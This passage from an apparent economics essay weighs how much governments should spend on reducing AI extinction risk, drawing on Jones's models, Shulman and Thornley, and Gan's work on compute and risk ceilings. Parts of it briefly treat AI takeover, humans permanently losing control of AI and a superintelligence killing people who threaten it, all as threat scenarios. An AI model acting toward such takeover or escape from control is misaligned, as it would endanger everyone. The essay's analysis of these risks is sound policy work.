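The left side is the satisfaction from an extra dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in the extinction probability from an extra dollar of safety spending, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, Jones rearranges the condition as:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure, so 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. Jones uses a risk of 1% over the next two decades. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of about $56,000 per person, or roughly 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives safety spending of roughly 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of income.

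Halving any of the three factors halves the result. Researchers have studied the value of life for decades, but there is almost no research on effectiveness. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts two question marks over the 0.01 in the slides for *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*.

### Jones's results

Effectiveness is unlikely to stay constant, because the first dollars should go to the most useful measures. Jones's full model therefore uses a curve that flattens as spending grows:

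δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. N people each spend x, and α is the effectiveness of their combined spending. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

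With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
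| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

More effective safety measures can reduce the optimal budget. If spending a year's GDP could eliminate 80% of the removable risk, optimal spending would fall from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because less money would be enough.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. In fewer than 2% of runs, it was above zero but below 1% of GDP. These percentages depend on the ranges that Jones chose and are not the probability that safety spending is worthwhile. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to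 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones. By comparison, DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column, puts global spending on existential risk from AI in 2024 at a little over $100 million.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports these large numbers by pointing to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so Jones argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. In a 2020 paper with two other economists, Jones estimated that people would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them.

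Jones accepts that the comparison has limits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to lose. A 4% loss in one year also equals only 0.4% a year over a decade, far less than the 15.8% in the baseline.

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) adds that Covid precautions mostly helped those who took them. People who stayed at home lowered their own risk, and governments that bought vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. A country that prevented human extinction would also protect everyone else. Lashkari points out that Covid caused identifiable deaths and its precautions had well-defined costs, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what spending would achieve. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. Its course is more predictable, and the United States spends about 0.6%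 to 1.2% of GDP on limiting it.

### The lowest risk that justifies any spending

Jones's model also shows when a country should spend nothing. This happens when the first dollar of safety spending does less good than a dollar of consumption:

αN × φδ₀ × value of life < 1

Jones doesn't turn this condition into a minimum probability, but simple arithmetic does. A typical 40-year-old American will have 30 years left after the ten-year period instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is about 120 years of consumption. Money can remove half of the risk, so φ is 0.5. The effectiveness term αN is 6.93 in the exact formula and 5 in an approximation that Jones uses. The minimum risk over the decade is then:

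- exact formula: 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 120) = 0.24%
- approximation: 1 ÷ (5 × 0.5 × 120) = 0.33%

If an agency could defend a lower bound on the probability that is above this minimum, it could justify some spending without a more exact estimate. But the same arithmetic gives a much higher minimum if safety measures are less effective, for example when either effectiveness parameter is five times lower.

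| Assumption | Minimum risk, exact | Minimum risk, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Money can remove 10% of the risk, not 50% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 10% of the removable part, not 50% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should support spending in the baseline case and oppose it in the other two. An agency therefore can't tell whether a probability is high enough without some idea of how much the spending would achieve.

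### A problem with the time units

The baseline result fails a basic check because people would be paying more for partial protection than complete protection is worth to them. Jones calculates that they would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP, in total, to eliminate all the removable risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, more than twice that maximum, and leaves a third of the removable risk in place.

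A calculation in dollars gives a similar result. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. For 340 million Americans, that prevents an expected 850,000 deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, the benefit is $8.5 trillion, less than a third of the cost.

This appears to be because the paper measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of safety spending as one. If the calculation counts all ten years, each result requires a risk ten times higher. Spending 8.3% of GDP is then best at a risk of 5% instead of 0.5%, and spending 15.8% is best at a risk of 10% instead of 1%. The minimum risk that justifies any spending rises to between 2.4% and 3.3%, so the best spending at Jones's baseline risk of 1% would be zero. The 5% median from the AI Impacts survey would still be above the new minimum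 if all of that risk fell within the decade. The 0.4% median from the tournament's forecasters is above the original minimum but well below the new one.

The error doesn't affect a simpler argument for a smaller budget. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion. If the deaths of all Americans count as a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, the spending breaks even, before discounting, when it lowers the ten-year risk by about 0.03 percentage points, or 1 in 3,400. That is about 3% of the risk for someone who puts it at 1%, and about 30% for someone who puts it at 0.1%.

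### When a minimum is enough

A minimum probability can show that some spending is justified, but not how much. In Jones's results as published, knowing that the risk exceeds 0.33% is enough to justify some spending, but the right amount could be 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5% or 23.2% if it is 2%. For the United States, that is a difference of more than $4 trillion a year.

A minimum probability may likewise be enough to decide whether to adopt a regulation, but not how strict to make it, because the value of each further requirement depends on how large the risk actually is.

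### The case for more spending without counting future generations

Many arguments for preventing extinction rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that democratic governments can't base policy on such arguments, because most voters care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist. A government that took the arguments literally would impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending. Shulman was an advisor to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

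They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

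Shulman and Thornley list measures that governments could take, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of that reduction follows in four steps:

1. It lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, because a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity.
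2. Across 330 million people, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per death, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted over ten years at 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The measures would therefore pass a cost-benefit test that ignored future generations. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate of the reduction is 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs.

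They say that their probabilities don't have to be accurate and that it is often enough for the risks to "exceed some low value". Their figures imply that this value depends on what share of the risk the measures remove. Cutting a 1.85% risk by 0.1 points removes about 5% of it. If the measures always removed that share, they would break even at a ten-year risk of about 1.15%, not far below the 1.85% estimate. If they always removed 27%, as in the 0.5-point case, they would break even at about 0.23%.

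Shulman and Thornley itemize costs of about $320 billion, of which up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their assumptions, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the ten-year risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate for AI is equivalent to about 1% per decade, so the AI measures would have to remove about 0.15% of that risk. If the true risk were a hundred times lower, they would have to remove 15%. A small program can therefore be justified by a much lower probability than a large one.

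The case for the pandemic measures is easier to check than the case for spending on AI safety. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, and Shulman and Thornley calculate that the measures would be worthwhile even if they prevented only a fifth of such pandemics. AI has no similar record of smaller disasters that could justify spending on AI safety by itself.

Shulman and Thornley's case also depends on safety spending being much more effective than Jones assumes. They assume that $400 billion reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is $4 trillion per point. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP reduces it by a quarter of a point, or about $124 trillion per point. Protecting all Americans from one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $34 trillion, before discounting. Safety spending is therefore well worth the money at Shulman and Thornley's price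 but not at Jones's, whatever the baseline risk. Neither paper measures the actual cost of reducing the risk. Shulman and Thornley say that a full defense of their figure would take more space than they have, and Jones tries a wide range of values.

An online post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the lower risks that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 0.73%. Removing one-hundredth of that risk would be worth about $8 billion to the United States, or $300 million a year. They put the chance by 2030 at 0.01%, and removing one-hundredth of that would be worth about $200 million in total. On these forecasts, a government should still pay for cheap and effective measures, but it would need strong evidence that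 a measure works before spending hundreds of billions on it.

### Who would pay

Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but points out that Jones doesn't say who would do it. If each national government paid on behalf of its own citizens, each would benefit from the others' spending and be tempted to leave the cost to them.

Small countries would have the least reason to pay. In Jones's condition for spending nothing, N is the number of people who contribute and benefit. A country with a tenth of the US population and the same income per person would get a tenth of the benefit from each dollar, so the minimum risk that justifies spending would be ten times higher. Countries that shared the cost would have a lower minimum than any of them would alone. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a $1 trillion program that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage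 points would be too expensive for the United States, on their cautious assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of nations.

Chevalier warns that if the United States restricted AI development, countries that wanted quick economic gains might speed up their own, which would be worse than refusing to contribute. Their faster development would cancel part of the reduction in risk, so American taxpayers would get less for their money than estimated in a single-country model.

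Chevalier looks at asteroid defense, which also protects every country at once, to see what governments actually pay to prevent extinction. By a rough estimate, US efforts over ten years cost $3 billion and lowered the chance of an impact fatal to the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies the government valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. If voters valued protection from AI at the same rate, Jones's minimum risk would again be ten times higher.

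Low spending doesn't prove that the low value is right. Chevalier suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a reason to consider extinction worse than that sum. When people die separately, the survivors can have children and the population can recover, but it can't recover if everyone dies at once. Humanity may therefore be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths.

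Companies have a similar problem, which Jones describes to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. In his account, each AI developer reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it keeps racing. Among other things, Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the money on safety research.

Developers can devote computing power as well as money to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from its work on more capable models. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance starts at 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Gan describes these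 numbers as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk, not as estimates. The source that requires the smaller sacrifice is the same at both levels of risk, so a regulator could identify it without agreeing on a probability.

### Doubts about the risk and what money can do

Some critics reject these calculations because they don't accept any estimate of the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. Forecasters have neither for human extinction through AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published figures as guesses. They also think that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it imposes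 costs, and that a guess doesn't provide them.

A minimum probability may not avoid this objection, even though it requires only that the risk exceed some low value. Narayanan and Kapoor show that forecasters' records are least informative for small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Even if the true risk from AI were one in a million, the second forecaster's estimate would be 1%, which is above Jones's original minimum of 0.24% to 0.33%.

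They also give reasons why published estimates may be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Lashkari warns that the wording of survey questions can affect the answers. These biases could explain the high estimates, but they don't show that the true risk is below the minimum. An agency that relied on this criticism to reject a rule would also be making a judgment about the probability.

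In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans questions the argument that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. Gans argues that people are unlikely to threaten a system that is very valuable to them, so it would have no need to kill them. This addresses only one route to catastrophe. Gans takes seriously the risk that people will use AI to cause harm, and half of Jones's concern is about such misuse, for example someone using AI to design a lethal virus.

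Other critics doubt that more money would help. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, notes that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and fears that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. If these critics are right, no probability of catastrophe would justify the spending.

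Lashkari objects that Jones treats safety spending as separate from AI development, when most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Gans says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. If so, a minimum probability calculated from research budgets alone would be too low, because it would leave out the cost of delay.

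## Decisions to slow or stop AI development, where the size of the risk matters more

A minimum probability of catastrophe that justifies a cheap rule can be far too low to justify a pause in AI development. Suppose a government can defend the claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of killing every American in the next ten years. If the lives of the whole population are valued at $3.4 quadrillion, the expected loss is at least $34 trillion. To break even, a testing rule that costs $20 billion over the decade would then have to remove about 1/1,700 of the risk, while a pause that costs $10 trillion would have to remove about 29% of it.

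A pause in AI development could be very costly because it would delay economic growth and medical progress. If AI would otherwise raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave income about 7% lower in every later year. At the current size of the US economy, that is more than $2 trillion a year. Some people would also die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure sooner.

### When 1% and 10% give opposite answers

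Suppose the $10 trillion pause removes a tenth of the ten-year risk. The benefit is $3.4 trillion if the baseline risk is 1% and $34 trillion if it is 10%, so the pause passes a cost-benefit test only in the second case. The break-even risk is about 2.9%, and published estimates fall on both sides of it. Changing other inputs can reverse either result, as the table shows.

| Baseline risk | Share the pause removes | Extra deaths from delayed treatments | Benefit | Cost | Worthwhile? |
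|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | None | $3.4 trillion | $10 trillion | No |
| 10% | 10% | None | $34 trillion | $10 trillion | Yes |
| 1% | 30% | None | $10.2 trillion | $10 trillion | Barely |
| 10% | 2% | None | $6.8 trillion | $10 trillion | No |
| 10% | 10% | 2.5 million | $34 trillion | $35 trillion | No |

All of these cases value a life at $10 million, no matter how rich people become. That is a poor assumption for a technology that might multiply incomes, because richer people would pay more to stay alive.

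### Faster growth against a one-time risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, compares growth and survival without fixing a price for life. If society adopts advanced AI, there is a one-time probability δ that everyone dies immediately. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Society should go ahead if:

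(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

Welfare here is the total satisfaction of everyone alive now and in the future, with later years discounted. The highest acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with the coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

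The table shows the highest acceptable risk in Jones's results. For the middle column, Jones assumes that AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%. For the last column, Jones assumes that AI makes consumption infinite at once but leaves the death rate unchanged.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
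| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In slides for a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones rounds these results to 33% with log utility, 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, and 25% if AI halves the death rate. The 2% figure matches the original results only when γ is 3.

The case where γ is 2 shows why diminishing returns matter so much. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, based on a value of a statistical life of about $10 million. On a scale where death scores 0, a year at today's consumption then scores 6. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. With growth rate g and Jones's discounting, welfare per person is:

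7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + g)

This comes to 325 with 2% growth and about 342 with 10% growth. AI makes people much richer but raises their welfare by only 5%, so it is not worth a 5% chance of losing everything.

This ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer lives. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Welfare rises by only about a third, from 342 to 458 with 10% growth, because later years are discounted. Jones points out that a person who avoids dying of cancer gains the same thing as one who avoids dying because of AI. An analyst who expects AI to bring faster growth but few medical advances should therefore accept much less risk than one who expects both.

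Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the loss from extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

In a simpler version of the model, a small change in the risk can reverse the answer. Society faces the risk in every year that it uses advanced AI, and another year of use is worthwhile if the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life is less than the growth rate. At a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss is 6% (1% × 6), less than the 10% gain from growth. With log utility, this justifies using AI for 40 years, with a 55-fold rise in consumption and a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss is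 12% and society should stop immediately. Even a risk estimate accurate to within a factor of two might therefore not settle whether to stop.

### Much lower limits in a similar model

Growiec and Prettner report stricter limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with an AI takeover that either kills everyone at once or raises growth to as much as 40%. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the acceptable risk is 45% with log utility, 0.28% when risk aversion is 1.5 and about 0.001% when it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

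The very low figures depend on the assumption that life is no better than death when consumption falls to a subsistence minimum. The results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would be roughly a dollar a year for an average American. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Under Jones's assumptions, the same risk aversion would allow a risk of about 10%. An agency that used the 0.28% limit would therefore be valuing each life at far more than the usual $10 million.

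Growiec and Prettner also expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to slow or stop development, and think these people are unusually willing to take risks. A country could therefore accept a risk that most of its citizens would refuse, even if everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe.

### The value of waiting

Both models treat AI as a choice between going ahead and giving it up. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until the risk is lower. Delay can be worthwhile even if it only shows how large the risk is, because a government can approve a system later but can't reverse a catastrophe. Economists call the ability to postpone such a decision a real option.

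Suppose a new AI system would bring $20 trillion in benefits if it is safe and cause a $400 trillion loss if it is not, and there is a 4% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now has an expected value of $3.2 trillion (0.96 × 20 − 0.04 × 400), so the release passes a simple cost-benefit test. But suppose waiting a year would reveal whether the system is safe and reduce the benefits by $1 trillion. The government could then approve the system if it is safe and block it if it is not, which raises the expected value to $18.2 trillion (0.96 × 19). The information is worth about $15 trillion after subtracting the cost of delay.

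In this example, a permanent ban makes sense only if the system has more than about a 4.8% chance of being unsafe, but a one-year delay makes sense above 0.25%. A low probability floor can therefore justify a delay even when it can't justify a ban. This depends on what people learn during the year. If research would expose only half of unsafe systems, the threshold for waiting doubles to 0.5%. If it would reveal nothing, waiting only postpones the same risk.

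Circular A-4 applies this reasoning to the timing of rules. If waiting would reduce uncertainty and some costs of acting are irreversible, an agency should count losing the chance to wait as a cost of acting immediately, and weigh it against the harm from delay. Postponing an AI rule usually lets development continue. Option value supports postponing the rule if the rule's costs are hard to undo, for example because a rival country would take the lead. It supports a temporary limit on developers if their next step is hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

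In their 2024 paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that society should adopt a technology gradually while it learns about the risks. Jones notes that the case for delay depends on the harm being at least partly irreversible. Joshua Gans finds, by contrast, that when a technology's risks become clear only through use, faster adoption is generally better.

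*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends that the regulator cap how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A company may know more than the regulator, but it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. If such a company goes slower than the cap, it probably has a reason that is good for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences in their model. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

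A related paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on experiments. This resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under supervision.

A speed limit works well even when the regulator doesn't know what companies know, but the regulator still has to start with its own probability that the technology is dangerous. A regulator that starts at 10% would generally set a lower limit than one that starts at 1%.

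### Slowing down when nobody knows how well safety research works

Slowing down also helps if researchers use the extra time to make AI safer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the risk of an existential catastrophe from each leading company, for example at 1% a month. It also wants to avoid delays long enough for a rival country to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk and the delay.

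Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. The main inputs are:

- At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI.
- Strong safety rules would lower that chance to 40%. Gan treats these rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start.
- A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late.
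- Computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers.

The first three come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the last is Gan's own illustration. Gan uses the fall from 75% to 40% to work out how productive safety research is. At the usual level of effort, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later risk.

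Gan sets the ceiling on risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, the most capable model would exceed that ceiling by a factor of 57, so researchers would have to halve its risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so they would need about 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

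One policy works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Companies spend the first year entirely on safety research, then develop AI on the original schedule, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so they need only an eighth of it to keep to that schedule and can put the rest into safety. At 69% productivity, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, another version of the policy would reduce that loss to 4.1%. Gan doesn't put a value on the remaining risk, so an agency would have to decide whether the safety was worth the lost services.

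The 75% figure is much higher than most estimates. Gan repeats the calculation with 25%, 10% and 5% and finds that the required productivity stays the same, because the ceiling falls along with the risk. If the ceiling stayed at 1.6% and the full-speed risk were 10%, the most capable model would exceed the ceiling only about fourfold, and safety research would need to be only about a fifth as productive as assumed. The probability therefore matters a great deal to a regulator that has already decided how much monthly risk to allow.

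Slowing down can make a catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from each month that a capable AI system is in use, and a slower schedule adds more of those months. With useless safety research, requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making them do their AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points. A year's pause at the very start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because companies come back with more computing power and pass through the dangerous stages faster, but a pause that begins after about month 13 raises it.

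In the companion paper on dividing up computing power, Gan asks how much a regulator loses by choosing a rule before it knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, measures how far each rule falls short of the best choice for each possibility, and picks the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also make models more capable, the chosen rule's risk is within 0.28 percentage points of the best available. When safety research also speeds up AI progress, the gap reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the computing power that becomes available once development ends.

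Even the best available rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe if the danger continues after development ends. Gan also calculates that, in this case, the regulator could eliminate the 5.9-point gap by learning whether safety research speeds up AI progress. Learning only whether that research is unproductive would not reduce the gap.

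## Choosing a policy when no probability can be defended

Under deep uncertainty, nobody can give a probability that informed people would accept, but an agency still has to decide whether to adopt a rule. Some economists think it should use a method that needs no probabilities. Others reply that it can't avoid probabilities, because any decision implies one.

### Whether some events have no usable probability

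In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes gave examples of uncertainty in 1937, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years, and wrote, "We simply do not know." Weisbach (2015) notes in *Legal Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* that deep uncertainty, Knightian uncertainty and ambiguity are names for the same condition.

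The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, quoted by Phillips-Robins (2022) in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, believe that people who put probabilities on pandemics, nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" mislead themselves and others. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, lists reasons why a probability might be missing, and all of them apply to an AI catastrophe: the event is new or can't be repeated, parts of a system interact unpredictably, or too many factors affect the outcome.

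Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He argued that we can treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event", because their choices reveal those probabilities. Commuters may say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the train, so they must think an attack very unlikely.

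A related argument is that a person who is willing to take one side of every bet is safe from a guaranteed loss only if their prices obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if a major AI accident happens by 2040, and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so a person who buys both is certain to lose $20. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

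But a person can also avoid this trap by refusing some bets. Someone who would pay at most $1 for the first ticket, and would sell it for no less than $10, is safe without settling on a single probability between 1% and 10%. Phillips-Robins answers that an agency that does nothing about a danger has also made a choice, so for policymakers "there is no backing away from the wager."

### What a decision reveals about the probability

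Phillips-Robins concludes that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking and that agencies should quantify extreme risks as far as they can. An agency can't avoid deciding, but its decision gives much less information than a probability would.

Suppose an agency adopts the $2 billion-a-year testing rule from the break-even example. If it cares only about expected value, it is acting as if the rule lowers the yearly risk by at least 1 in 5,000. It would have made the same decision if it believed the reduction was 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 10. If it instead adopted the rule because Congress told it to, its decision isn't evidence of what it believes.

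Betting arguments don't show that the probability implied by a person's choices is reliable. One official could put the risk of catastrophe at 0.001% and another at 50%, and both could bet consistently. The philosopher Jon Elster observed that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on it. Sunstein makes the same point with two Labrador retrievers, whose reactions to cars and strangers also imply probabilities.

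Phillips-Robins has a better argument for numbers, which is that the alternatives rely on the same flawed human judgment. An official who follows a rule of thumb is as open to bias as one who estimates a probability, but the estimate is easier to criticize and improve. This is a good reason for an agency to state the assumptions behind its decision, for example by defending the last step of its break-even analysis.

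A published point probability would be more precise than the decision requires, and others could use it for decisions it was not meant to support, such as whether to pause AI development.

### Maximin, minimax regret and expected value

An agency that follows maximin picks the policy whose worst result is least bad. An agency that follows minimax regret first works out each policy's regret in each scenario, which is how much worse the policy turns out than the best policy for that scenario. It then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Gan used minimax regret to choose a rule for dividing up computing power.

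The table applies these methods to an AI testing rule, using invented numbers and giving results in billions of dollars. The rule costs $20 billion over ten years. A catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and testing would prevent some catastrophes but miss others. The last two rows use expected value. In the low set of probabilities, there is a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that testing would prevent and a 0.09% chance of one it would miss. In the high set, the chances are 1% and 4%.

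| Scenario or method | No rule | Testing rule | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0 | −20 | No rule |
| Catastrophe that testing would prevent | −10,000 | −20 | Testing rule |
| Catastrophe that testing would miss | −10,000 | −10,020 | No rule |
| Maximin (worst result) | −10,000 | −10,020 | No rule |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 9,980 | 20 | Testing rule |
| Expected value, low probabilities | −10 | −29 | No rule |
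| Expected value, high probabilities | −500 | −420 | Testing rule |

Maximin rejects the safety rule, even though it sounds like the most cautious method. Testing can't prevent every catastrophe, so the worst result with the rule is a catastrophe plus the cost of testing. Phillips-Robins makes a similar criticism: no policy rules out the worst pandemic, so maximin can't help an official choose among measures against one. Whoever lists the scenarios can also decide the outcome. If the agency left out the third scenario, maximin would favor testing, because the worst result would be −20 with testing and −10,000 without it.

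Minimax regret has the opposite fault. It would favor the testing rule at any cost below $5 trillion, even if the chance of a preventable catastrophe were one in a billion.

The expected-value method needs only one probability, that of a catastrophe that testing would prevent. The rule passes if this probability is above 0.2% over the ten years. An agency that can defend a figure above or below 0.2% doesn't need the other methods.

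### Whether precaution gives any guidance

The precautionary principle is looser than maximin. In its general form, uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for failing to act against it. In its strongest form, the government must regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm, and whoever creates the risk has the burden of proof.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction both create risks, so it forbids both. Research on new pathogens might cause a pandemic or help to stop one. AI might destroy humanity or cure its worst diseases, so the principle counts against both building it and banning it. Phillips-Robins adds the case of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the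 trials missed. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would have to reject it.

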